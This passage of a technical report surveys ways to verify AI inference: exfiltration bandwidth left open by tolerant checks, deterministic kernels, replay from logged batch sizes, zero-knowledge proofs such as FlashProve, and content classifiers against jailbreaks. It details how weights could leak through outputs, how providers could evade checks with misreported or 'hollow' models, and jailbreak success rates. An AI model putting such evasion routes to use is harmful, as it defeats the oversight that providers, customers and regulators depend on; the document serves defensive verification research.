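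This is a reduction of about 200 times compared with unchecked output, but a large data centre produces a great many tokens. Cankaya and colleagues, who designed a gateway device for data-centre traffic, worked out the total for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second:

**200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 bit = 40 million bits per second**

At 40 Mbit/s, an attacker could move a terabyte, roughly the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter, in about 2.3 days. This assumes that every GPU serves at full capacity and that the attacker controls every output. An attacker who controlled 1% of the outputs would need about 230 days, but could still move about 4 gigabytes a day, plenty for source code or other small secrets. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest leak that their gateway would leave open.

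Cankaya argues that a tolerance also lets a provider blame ordinary rounding for differences that could come from modified software or unreported requests. With exact replay, any difference counts as a failure.

The difference matters most when a penalty follows automatically. In EigenAI, a commercial system for verifiable inference, operators put down a deposit, and a committee of verifiers re-runs disputed requests. If the committee's output differs from the operator's by even one byte, the operator loses its deposit. Alves and colleagues model the incentive with the gain from cheating *G*, the deposit *S* and the probability of a check *π*. Cheating loses money on average when

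**(1 − *π*)*G* − *πS* < 0**

If the deposit is 99 times the gain, checking slightly more than 1% of requests is enough. But this only works if honest operators never fail a check. During testing, Alves and colleagues traced some mismatches to faulty memory, and now require operators to use error-correcting memory.

### Kernels that ignore the batch

Batch-invariant kernels add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. This is slower because no single order is fastest for every batch. Always splitting a sum across processors adds unnecessary work in large batches, but never splitting it leaves most of the GPU idle in small ones. Zhao and colleagues found that a decode step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. Matrix multiplication accounted for most of the increase.

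Batch-invariant kernels do make outputs repeatable. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), a study of how models reason, checked this in its own experiments. A second run of Llama-3.1-70B with these kernels reproduced 50 of 50 answers exactly. With default kernels, a second run of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B reproduced only one of 50, though its answers were long and so had more chances to diverge.

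Published slowdowns vary widely. In the speed test in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a job that took 26 seconds with standard vLLM took 42 with deterministic kernels, an increase of 62%. Cankaya cites the same post for a throughput loss of about 20%, but 62% more time means a loss of 38%. Two weeks after that post, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, another open-source inference engine, but still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging.

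Researchers found larger slowdowns in 2026, when they tested the engines' built-in deterministic modes on bigger models and heavier traffic. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's mode reduced throughput by up to 74%, so the same work could take nearly four times the GPU time. Xin and colleagues measured delays per token of 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal level. The highest figures overstate the extra computation because requests arrived faster than the slowed server could handle them and the queue kept growing.

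EigenAI has the lowest measured overhead, at 1.8%. Alves and colleagues ran it on H100s with a batch of only 8 requests, and their engine builds on llama.cpp, which has a much simpler set of kernels than vLLM. The result shows that determinism can add little overhead in a system designed for it, but it is weak evidence about a busy commercial server. DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 model (2026) would be better evidence, since V4 is a large production model with batch-invariant kernels. Cankaya writes that the report claims minimal overhead overall and negligible overhead for decode, but he doesn't give a number.

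### Getting the speed back

Several newer systems keep the fast kernels and control their inputs. Zhao and colleagues noticed that most standard kernels treat every position in a batch alike, so a request's result changes only when the batch size does. Their system, CoRun, therefore processes each prompt alone and pads every decode batch to the same size, which was 256 requests in their tests. On three large models, its throughput was 15–324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But the padding wastes computation when few users are active. With a single request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padded size exceeded 64.

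*BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch. This added 5.4–6.9% to the running time for batches of four on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled it.

Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the engine chooses and configures them based on the batch. Detent, by Xin and colleagues, makes these choices independent of the batch by fixing as few values as possible. One program finds which values must be fixed. There were six for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A second program picks the fastest settings for the expected traffic, which takes about 10 to 20 minutes per workload. If the traffic changes, the settings can become a poor fit. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B-A3B took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for a different kind of traffic.

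| Source | Model and hardware | Method | Time relative to ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* | Qwen3-8B | Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | 1.62 |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | SGLang's deterministic mode, two fastest versions | 1.24–1.46 |
| Alves and colleagues | llama.cpp-based engine, H100 | Custom kernels, batch of 8 | 1.018 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3 | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Up to about 3.8 |
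| *BlockLock* | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | Fixed batch shape, batch of 4 | 1.05–1.07 |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67–10.3 per token |
| Xin and colleagues | Same | Detent, tuned for each load | 1.04–1.17 per token |

Some rows in the table report total time, others throughput or delay, and only throughput converts directly into the overhead ratio. For Llama-3.1-8B on one H100, Detent kept 95–96% of ordinary throughput, or 4–5% more GPU time. In the same tests, SGLang's deterministic mode needed about 17–20% more GPU time. The model always output the most likely token in those tests. With seeded random sampling, which is closer to how people use chatbots, Detent's overhead was 9% for Llama-3.1-8B, 15% for Llama-3.1-70B and 19% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

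Even the smaller slowdowns add much more compute than the replay does. In the earlier example, replaying 1% of requests added 0.5% to the compute. A 4% slowdown on all traffic adds eight times as much, and a 34% slowdown adds 68 times as much.

Making only the checked requests repeatable would take less compute. *LLM-42* describes a system that generates tokens with the fast kernels, checks them in a pass with a fixed batch shape and discards any that differ, so only requests marked as deterministic add overhead. This is useful for a developer who wants to repeat an experiment. But with sampled verification, the provider can't know in advance which requests to mark, so it has to make all of them repeatable and saves no compute.

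### Recording the batch instead

Cankaya's method avoids the slowdown altogether. If the order of additions depends on the batch and the software, a verifier who knows both can reproduce it. The provider runs its usual software and records:

1. the type of GPU,
2. the exact weights in the format it used,
3. how it split the model across GPUs, separately for prefill and decode,
4. the versions of all relevant software, including any custom kernels,
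5. the batch size at each step.

The first four rarely change, so only the batch size needs continuous logging. If a server mixes prefill and decode in one step, it must also record which phase each request was in and how long each request was. With a decode step every 30 milliseconds and four bytes per entry, the batch sizes for one copy of a model take up only about 11 megabytes a day.

Cankaya tested this with unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families. Repeated runs under the same recorded conditions were identical to the last bit, except where the integer-unpacking kernels described above added numbers in random order. Different GPUs of the same type also produced identical results, even at different cloud companies. The content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result, so the verifier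 doesn't need to see other users' text to check one answer.

The verifier doesn't need the same hardware that ran the inference. Cankaya built a program that imitates Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, including how their circuits group additions and approximate certain functions. For one of these functions, the program uses a 4-gigabyte table of results for every possible 32-bit input. The program reproduced a full pass through Qwen3-4B. In a test of the model's attention block on 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million intermediate values exactly.

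Such imitation is slow, but sampling limits how much of it is needed. Re-running 3,200 average OpenRouter requests a day on a model with 100 billion active parameters would occupy about three high-end server processors. Cankaya multiplies this by at least ten to allow for the imitation, which gives around 30. His most demanding case has ten times as many requests, with 100,000 tokens in each, and requires 275 processors before that multiplication. This figure assumes that the processors run at their theoretical peak. At the 60% utilization he uses for the smaller case, the number is about 460, or 4,600 after multiplying by ten.

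The sampled requests may be less independent than the detection estimate assumes. Cankaya reaches 3,200 requests by picking 50 batches of 64, because requests in a batch are convenient to re-run together. The 96% chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1% of requests therefore holds only if the misreported requests are spread evenly across batches. If they are all in the same 0.1% of batches, the verifier has only 50 independent chances to find them, and the probability falls to about 5%. Picking the 3,200 requests independently would restore the 96% chance, but the verifier might then have to re-run up to 3,200 batches.

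Exact replay of ordinary inference also prevents the verifier from using prefill to reduce its compute. Xin and colleagues note that a GPU groups numbers differently when it prefills 150 tokens than when it prefills 100 and decodes 50. To match every bit, the verifier must repeat the decode steps with the original batch size. In the units used earlier, replaying a request with 1,000 prompt tokens and 500 output tokens then takes 750 units instead of 375, even if the verifier checks the whole batch so that no compute is wasted. Replaying 1% of traffic adds 1% to the compute, which is still far less than most deterministic kernels add. Detent lets the verifier use prefill for the whole text. In its tests, processing all the text at once gave exactly the same probabilities as generating it token by token, for all 512 answers from each of three models.

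The two remedies also differ in what the verifier can detect. With ordinary kernels, a wrong batch size in the log usually produces the wrong bits, so the verifier can detect requests that the provider left out. Batch-invariant kernels remove this check because their output doesn't depend on the batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could therefore require kernels that are sensitive to whatever the verifier needs to check.

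### The objection from software updates

Exact replay is difficult in practice because AI companies constantly change their software, mostly to make it faster, and any change to a kernel can alter the bits it produces. If verification required everyone to freeze an approved set of software, all inference would fall behind the state of the art, and every update would invalidate the verifier's setup.

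The evidence supports part of this. Alves and colleagues tell operators to keep the exact versions of CUDA and the GPU driver unchanged, and to use one type of GPU throughout a deployment. Xin and colleagues have to repeat their analysis for each engine version. They also found that SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast on a recent version as on an older one, so a provider that had to keep the older version would have needed 76% more GPU time for the same work.

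The provider can still make updates if it records which version produced each answer. The verifier then needs an archive of old versions and either the matching GPUs or a program that imitates them. Some updates don't change the results. On A100s, Cankaya got identical bits from CUDA 12.8 and 12.9 because the newer version didn't change the kernels for that GPU. Updates are harder to handle for a verifier who has to imitate the hardware, since a new kernel may add numbers in a way the program doesn't yet cover. Cankaya's program handles only Nvidia GPUs and doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, although he expects that adding them will require no new types of arithmetic.

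DeepSeek already runs deterministic kernels in production, according to Zhao and colleagues for debugging, stable training and reproducible results. Other developers have similar reasons to use them. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from them, and small numerical differences between the two stages can ruin the training. Xin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ordinary kernels and again with Detent. With ordinary kernels, its average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 between steps 299 and 500. With Detent, the reward rose to 0.84 by step 600, though each token took 18% longer. Developers who adopt deterministic kernels for training have already done much of the engineering that exact verification needs.

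Some common ways of saving compute still conflict with exact repeatability. Many providers store intermediate values in 8 bits and scale them to fit that range. If the scale depends on the largest value anywhere in the batch, one user's request affects another's result. Xin and colleagues note that fixing the choice of kernels cannot prevent this. The provider would have to use a constant scale or compute a separate one for each token.

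## Proving inference cryptographically

Replay works only for a verifier who has the model's weights, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier needs neither the weights nor a GPU. The provider does extra computation to produce a file that anyone can use to check that the answer came from the model the provider committed to.

The extra computation these proofs require has been the obstacle to using them. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described them as infeasible for large models. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which proves answers from a model with 400 billion parameters on a single GPU. A proof still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as the inference it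 covers, so a provider could realistically prove only a small sample of its answers.

### From the weights to a short proof

The procedure has five steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, once per model.
2. It answers requests as usual and keeps each prompt and answer.
3. For a request it has to prove, it repeats the computation in a form the proof system can handle and records every step.
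4. It shows that the record follows from the committed weights. Random challenges reduce this claim about billions of numbers to claims about a few.
5. It sends the proof, which the verifier checks against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

A proof system must be complete, meaning that an honest provider can always produce a proof the verifier accepts, and sound, meaning that a dishonest one practically never can. If the proof is also short and reveals nothing about the secret data except that the claim is true, cryptographers call it a zkSNARK, for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge".

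In a non-interactive proof, the provider computes the challenges itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so the verifier does not have to be present to issue them. Changing any of that data would change the challenges, so the provider can't adjust its data to suit them. But it can retry in private as often as it likes, so each attempt at forgery must have a tiny chance of success. FlashProve is designed for 128-bit security, meaning a forger would need about 2^128 attempts.

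Some older proof systems need a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a framework that doesn't need this setup, which matters when the provider and verifier don't trust each other.

### Checking a matrix product at random points

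Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. A protocol called sumcheck lets a verifier check a matrix product without redoing the multiplication. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The protocol first turns each matrix into a formula. If the rows and columns are numbered 0 and 1, these formulas give the entries:

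- A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y
- B(y, z) = 5 + 2y + z
- C(x, z) = 19 + 24x + 3z + 4xz

For example, A(1, 0) = 3, the first entry in the second row of A. The rule for multiplying matrices becomes

**C(x, z) = A(x, 0) × B(0, z) + A(x, 1) × B(1, z)**

This holds for all values of x and z, including values such as 3 that match no row or column. The verifier can therefore test the product at a random point:

1. The verifier picks x = 3 and z = 2. The provider's claimed product gives C(3, 2) = 19 + 72 + 6 + 24 = 121.
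2. The provider sends the formula g(y) = A(3, y) × B(y, 2), which works out as 49 + 21y + 2y². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121.
3. The verifier picks y = 5 and computes g(5) = 204. It then needs only one value from each matrix: A(3, 5) = 12 and B(5, 2) = 17. Their product is 204, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the provider claims that the last entry of C is 51 instead of 50. Then C(3, 2) becomes 127, and the true g no longer gives the right sum, so the provider has to send a different quadratic that adds up to 127. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two values of y, so the false one fails in step 3 unless the verifier picks one of those values. In real systems, the verifier picks from so many values that this practically never happens.

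The savings grow with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices directly takes about 69 billion multiplications. Sumcheck halves the number of terms in each round, so it reduces the product to one value from each matrix in 12 rounds. If A is the layer's input and B holds the model's weights, the provider supplies B's value with a proof that it matches the commitment. A is also the output of the previous layer, so the verifier can check its value by applying the same procedure to that layer. The verifier repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the prompt, which it already knows.

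This layer-by-layer method is called GKR, after its inventors Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* argues that it suits neural networks because they have many layers. In the simple version above, the formula g would reveal information about the weights, so zero-knowledge systems mask such messages with random numbers.

### Why rounding and softmax are expensive

Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication. Language models also work with fractions, exponentials and comparisons, which are much harder to prove.

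Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, where nothing is ever rounded. The provider therefore has to convert the model's fractions to integers. With a scale of 100, for example, 0.37 becomes 37 and 0.52 becomes 52. Their product is 1,924, which has to be divided by 100 to return to the original scale, leaving 19. A provider that could round as it pleased could steer the model's output, so it has to prove the division:

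**1,924 = 19 × 100 + 24**

The provider also has to prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 99. Otherwise it could claim that the result was 18 with a remainder of 124. Proving this range takes more computation because numbers modulo a prime wrap around and have no natural order. The usual solution is a lookup, in which the provider proves that every remainder appears in a public table of allowed values. One proof can cover many lookups, but the provider still has to process every value.

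Softmax, which the model uses to calculate how much each token influences the others, needs lookups for a different reason. It computes e^score for each score and divides the results by their total, and no short formula of additions and multiplications gives e^score exactly. The table therefore has to list each input with its output. For 16-bit inputs it has 65,536 rows, but for 32-bit inputs it would have over four billion. The 2024 system zkLLM avoids such a table by splitting each input into parts and using the fact that e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b.

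The number of lookups is large. A typical model with 13 billion parameters has 40 layers with 40 attention heads each. On a text of 2,048 tokens, each head compares about 2.1 million pairs of tokens. Each pair needs an exponential, so the total is 3.4 billion. A GPU computes these quickly, but the provider has to prove every one. By contrast, matrix multiplication takes up most of the time in ordinary inference, but sumcheck lets the provider prove 69 billion multiplications by working through matrices with only 17 million entries each.

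Much of the progress has therefore come from handling these steps better. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) merged several checks on the non-linear layers into one and rearranged the computation so that more of it could run in parallel. It proved a GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds, nearly 200 times faster than an earlier general-purpose system. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its smallest version has only 124 million parameters.

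### How far the cost has fallen

Published figures are hard to compare because they cover different models, hardware and parts of the computation. The table shows each proving time divided by the number of tokens and by the billions of parameters the model uses per token.

| System | Model and hardware | Parameters per token | Seconds per token | Seconds per token and billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
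| zkLLM | 13-billion-parameter model, one A100 | 13 billion | 0.39 | 0.030 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 0.12 billion | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, one DGX Spark | 17 billion | 51 | 3.0 |
| FlashProve, one request at a time | Llama 4 Maverick, one H100 | 17 billion | 0.057 | 0.0033 |
| FlashProve, 24 requests at a time | Llama 4 Maverick, one H100 | 17 billion | 0.009 | 0.0005 |

The zkLLM row is based on interpreting its 803 seconds as the time for a pass over 2,048 tokens. On that basis, FlashProve is about 56 times as fast per token and parameter. The H100 is perhaps two or three times as fast as the A100, so better methods account for an improvement of about 20 to 30 times in two and a half years. If the slower timing of zkLLM by Xia and colleagues is more accurate, the total improvement is about 200 times instead of 56.

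DeepProve, published in 2026, proves more of the computation than the earlier systems in the table, though its results look worse. According to its code documentation, *DeepProve*, it covers every layer from the first processing of the tokens to the choice of the next one, and works with GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2. It proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. In Xia and colleagues' test of a 270-million-parameter model on a 64-token text, the speed works out at only 14 tokens a minute, so it seems to depend heavily on the setup.

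Some other published speeds are hard to assess. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* discusses a preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one processor core, without describing the experimental setup. It also covers Attestable, a company that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and said it had solved the problem of practical proofs. Attestable ran its benchmarks on one H100 and calls them alpha results. Its system handles texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

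### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team developed FlashProve with researchers from the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers sends each token through one of 128 specialised subnetworks and through another subnetwork that all tokens share. The model therefore uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token.

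FlashProve proves only the subnetworks that ran. It also has to prove that the model selected the right ones, since a provider could otherwise substitute others. The proof hides which subnetworks ran, because knowing this would reveal something about the weights, but it doesn't hide the model's architecture.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that setup takes about 39 minutes per model and covers roughly 16 million requests. The verifier downloads about 6.5 megabytes once, and then 18.78 megabytes for each request of 1,024 tokens. Checking a proof takes 21 seconds on one processor thread and 17 seconds on 24. Because the extra threads save only four seconds, a verifier with many proofs can check them faster by giving each its own thread.

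Proving needs one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights take up about 232 gigabytes, so FlashProve keeps them in the server's ordinary memory and loads them onto the GPU a piece at a time. Doing this for a single request would be wasteful, so FlashProve proves many at once. 孙小雯 (Sun Xiaowen, 2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, gives the timings from the technical report. One request took 58 seconds and a batch of 24 took 223 seconds, so batching raised the speed from 17.6 to 110 tokens per second. A batch of 64 reached 123 tokens per second, but Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that the developers consider this size unreliable on an 80-gigabyte card.

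The rate of 110 tokens per second counts both prompt and answer tokens. In the main test, each proof covered a window of 1,024 tokens but confirmed only the first token of the answer. Confirming every answer token did not measurably change the proving time, which makes sense because a single pass over the text covers every position. Counting only answer tokens, the rate was 39.1 per second, so the answers made up a little over a third of each window.

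The only earlier proof of this model came from VerInf, an open-source system. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, and the 93.6-gigabyte proof took another 17.7 hours to check on 20 processor cores. FlashProve is about 5,700 times as fast per token, but much of the difference comes from hardware and batching. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer much weaker than an H100, and FlashProve is only about 900 times as fast when it handles a single request. Proof size is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on the computer's speed. FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller, although the two systems did not prove exactly the same task.

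#### The quality of the evidence

Claude, Anthropic's model, helped write the proof system FlashProve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic regards Claude's design choices as hard to audit. The team therefore wrote the main security guarantees, including completeness, soundness and zero knowledge, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof.

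FlashProve comes with two programs for checking proofs. One is written in Lean and is slow, but it is guaranteed to accept only statements the soundness theorem covers. The other is written in C++ for everyday use, and it always agreed with the first in tests, which is strong evidence that it is correct but not a proof. Pogorelec points out that the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and that the team does not promise that all three match. A person also has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express the right guarantees. The program that generates proofs has no formal guarantees. A bug there should not let a false answer through, because the verifier would still reject it, but it could leak information about the weights.

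#### The limits of the prototype

The tested version proves the computation of a slightly different model from the one a provider would normally serve. It uses publicly available 4-bit weights, converted into a model that calculates only with integers. An ordinary server uses floating-point numbers, so even an honest provider's server will sometimes pick a different token from the integer model, and that answer will have no valid proof. The provider can serve the integer model instead, which may be slower or less accurate, or the verifier can tolerate some mismatches, which allows the same leaks as it does in replay.

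In the main test, the proof showed that the token was the one with the highest probability under the model. Chatbots usually sample tokens at random, so a proof for them would also have to cover the random numbers, which Token-DiFR handles with a shared seed.

The limit of 1,024 tokens is a bigger practical obstacle. The average OpenRouter request is about six times as long, and programming agents often read hundreds of thousands of tokens. Attention compares pairs of tokens, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so longer texts will take more proving time per token.

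FlashProve also sends customers the answer first and proves it later on separate hardware. If an attacker has tampered with the server, a customer may act on a malicious answer before the proof fails, and the failed proof can't undo a leak of secrets through an answer. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", and Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other developer plans to deploy it.

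### What "72 times" is measured against

Constantin puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. Sun Xiaowen reports that the researchers compared the proving time with the time vLLM needed to prefill the same 24 requests on eight H100s, with 8-bit floating-point weights. Per GPU, proving took 72 times as long in the ordinary comparison and 94 times as long when vLLM ran at the highest load they tested.

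This baseline leaves out decode. In the units used earlier (1 to decode a token, 0.25 to prefill one), prefilling all 1,024 tokens takes 256 units. If 363 of those tokens are the answer, as the throughput figures suggest, prefilling the other 661 and decoding the answer takes about 165 + 363 = 528 units. Against this baseline, the overhead is only 35 to 46 times.

The comparison could also be too favourable to FlashProve, because the vLLM server was not very fast. A multiple of 72 implies that the server prefilled about 8,000 tokens per second on each GPU. By Cankaya's formula, this is around 270 trillion operations per second, or 14% of an H100's theoretical maximum with 8-bit numbers. The server reached about 18% at the highest load. A well-tuned server that reached 40% would finish the same work in less than half the time, which would raise the multiple to over 200.

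The true overhead could be half the published figure or more than double it, depending on the baseline. The published range of 72 to 94 times is a reasonable working estimate, but the overhead will rise if inference gets faster and proving does not. Prefill is the right baseline for comparing proofs with replay because a replay is a prefill. One proof takes about as much GPU time as 72 to 94 replays, so replay will almost always be the better choice for a verifier who is allowed to have the weights.

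### Proving only a sample

Overheads of this size become practical if the provider proves only a random sample of requests. The overhead is then the share of requests sampled multiplied by the overhead of one proof. For 1 request in 1,000, this is 72/1,000 to 94/1,000, or 7.2–9.4%. To stay under 1%, the provider must prove fewer than 1 request in 7,200 at the lower figure, or fewer than 1 in 9,400 at the higher one.

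| Requests proved | Overhead at 72 times | Overhead at 94 times | Proofs per day for a million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,200% | 9,400% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 72% | 94% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.2% | 9.4% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 7,200 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 139 |
| 1 in 9,400 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 106 |

Detection depends on the number of proofs, as it does with replay. A provider with a million requests a day and a budget of 1% can prove 106 to 139 of them. The sampling formula gives a 95% chance of detecting misreporting within a day if it affects 2–3% of requests. If it affects only 0.1%, reaching the same chance takes three to four weeks. If the provider has swapped in a cheaper model for all its customers, the first proof would reveal it.

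Larger services can run more proofs at the same relative overhead. With OpenRouter's roughly 330 million requests a day, an overhead of 1% would allow 35,000 to 46,000 proofs, enough to detect misreporting of 0.01% within a day. A fixed number of proofs takes little hardware. FlashProve needs about 9.3 seconds of GPU time per request when it proves requests in a batch, so the 3,200 checks in the earlier examples would take a little over eight hours on one H100. This estimate assumes requests of 1,024 tokens, and requests of average length would take at least six times as long.

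Sampling also reduces the amount of proof data. Proofs for all 330 million requests would take up about 6 petabytes a day, even if each request were short enough for FlashProve. Proofs for one request in 9,400 would take up less than a terabyte a day.

#### What the provider must commit to first

As with replay, the provider must commit to a record of every request, including the full prompt, before the verifier draws the sample. For proofs, it must also commit beforehand to the weights and the exact rules for converting them to integers.

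The verifier also needs to know how many requests there were, or the provider could leave out the suspicious ones. Customers can help by keeping a hash of each answer they receive and checking that it appears in the provider's records.

Customers often can't check the full prompt, because commercial products usually add their own instructions before the user's text and many companies keep them secret. A proof about the complete input doesn't help a customer who has seen only part of it. The provider could commit to the hidden instructions and prove that it used the same ones each time, but the customer still wouldn't know what they contain.

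Once these commitments exist, the provider can produce the proofs whenever it has spare GPUs, so only the hashing has to keep up with incoming requests.

### Cheaper proofs with weaker guarantees

Anchuri and colleagues' protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* checks one path at a time, giving up some certainty to save compute. Commitments are fast because the provider only hashes values it has already calculated. It doesn't have to convert the model to integers or prove each exponential.

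A full proof makes forgery practically impossible, but a check of one path can easily miss a fault elsewhere. The protocol's security rests on the statistical observation that models that behave differently also tend to have different internal values throughout. The paper tested this on an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. A provider that ran the wrong model would therefore have to fake values almost everywhere, and a check of a random path would have a fair chance of finding an inconsistency. This is an observation about typical models, whereas the soundness of a zkSNARK rests on mathematics that holds for every model.

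Repeating the check partly makes up for this weakness. If one check had only a 5% chance of exposing a false computation, 60 independent checks would expose it with a probability of about 95%. The protocol therefore suits routine audits of a provider that handles many requests and would lose a lot if caught. It is a poor fit for a single important answer, such as a model's approval of safety-critical software, where the verifier may have only one computation to check. The protocol also shows the client some of the model's internal values, which a zero-knowledge proof would hide.

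### A correct proof of a hollow model

Even a perfect proof shows only that the answer follows from the committed weights, not how good those weights are. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, call what existing systems guarantee "equational correctness" and show that it is less than customers may assume. A set of weights can have the size and architecture of a large model and pass verification while describing a trivial computation. The provider can then produce valid proofs without doing the work that the advertised size suggests.

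This is a serious problem if only the provider knows what it committed to. For an open-weight model, an auditor can check that the commitment matches the published weights. For a secret model, an independent evaluator can test the service and demand proofs for the answers. If those proofs use the same commitment that customers see, customers know they are getting the model the evaluator tested. A hollow model would then have to match the real model's test scores, and a provider that could achieve this with much less computation would have little reason to hide it.

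Evaluation helps less when the verifier wants to know the amount of computation itself. Some proposals to slow down AI development would require companies to use certain chips for inference and not to train stronger models. Anthropic suggests that regulators could ask for proofs of the inference performed over a given period. Sun Xiaowen notes that these proofs could not rule out undeclared training. Gong and colleagues' work raises another problem, since the proved inference may have used far fewer chips than the declared model would need. A regulator would have to inspect the committed weights or find another way to measure what the chips were doing.

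Proofs are better suited to showing that a particular model made a particular attempt. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who wants to show that a known model used at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a software update and found none. At FlashProve's speed for answer tokens, proving this would take about seven hours on one H100. However, the model would have to search in windows of 1,024 tokens, and few real security reviews would fit in one.

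## Running a content classifier beside the model

Replay and proofs can show that the declared model produced an answer, but not whether the answer was safe to give. Checking safety requires a content classifier, which has to read all the traffic, because a sample could miss a dangerous answer, and has to catch harmful content before the user sees it. The classifier therefore adds computation to every request, which developers usually report as a share of the monitored model's compute.

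### The cost of a separate classifier

The simplest design is a second, smaller language model that reads the same text. Both models need about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the twos cancel:

**overhead = (classifier's active parameters × tokens it reads) / (monitored model's active parameters × tokens it processes)**

OpenAI's open-weight safety model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion per token, according to Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. Suppose it reads an average OpenRouter request of 6,000 tokens beside a model with 100 billion active parameters:

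**(3.6 billion × 6,000) / (100 billion × 6,000) = 3.6%**

The same classifier would add 21% beside Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 17 billion parameters per token. The overhead is lower in GPU time, because the classifier can prefill tokens that the monitored model had to decode. If prefilling takes a quarter as long as decoding, as in the earlier examples, the 3.6% overhead falls to 2.8%. A classifier that checks an answer while the model is still writing it saves less time, because it has to process the text in small pieces.

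Some classifiers also process more than the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy along with the content and reasons about it before giving a verdict. A policy of 1,000 tokens and 200 tokens of reasoning would raise the 3.6% to 4.3%. The extra computation lets a developer change the rules by editing the policy instead of retraining the classifier.

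The best-known published figure for inference overhead is higher, at 23.7%. It comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which used two copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One classified the prompt, and the other scored the answer after every token and could stop it midway. Their training data came from language models that followed a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited topics, in this case about chemical weapons. The guarded system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) of kinds held back from training, compared with 14% for Sonnet alone. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

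The 23.7% is a ratio of prices, not of measured computation. Sharma and colleagues took the average length of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai (19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens) and multiplied it by Anthropic's prices for each model. That ratio equals the compute overhead only if the two models' prices are proportional to their compute. The refusal figure of 0.38 points comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 of them. It also depends on what the constitution covers, and with a different one the same method wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic.

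The paper's most quoted result comes from tests of an earlier prototype, which refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Testers spent over 3,000 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on nearly all prohibited questions.

### Screening in two stages

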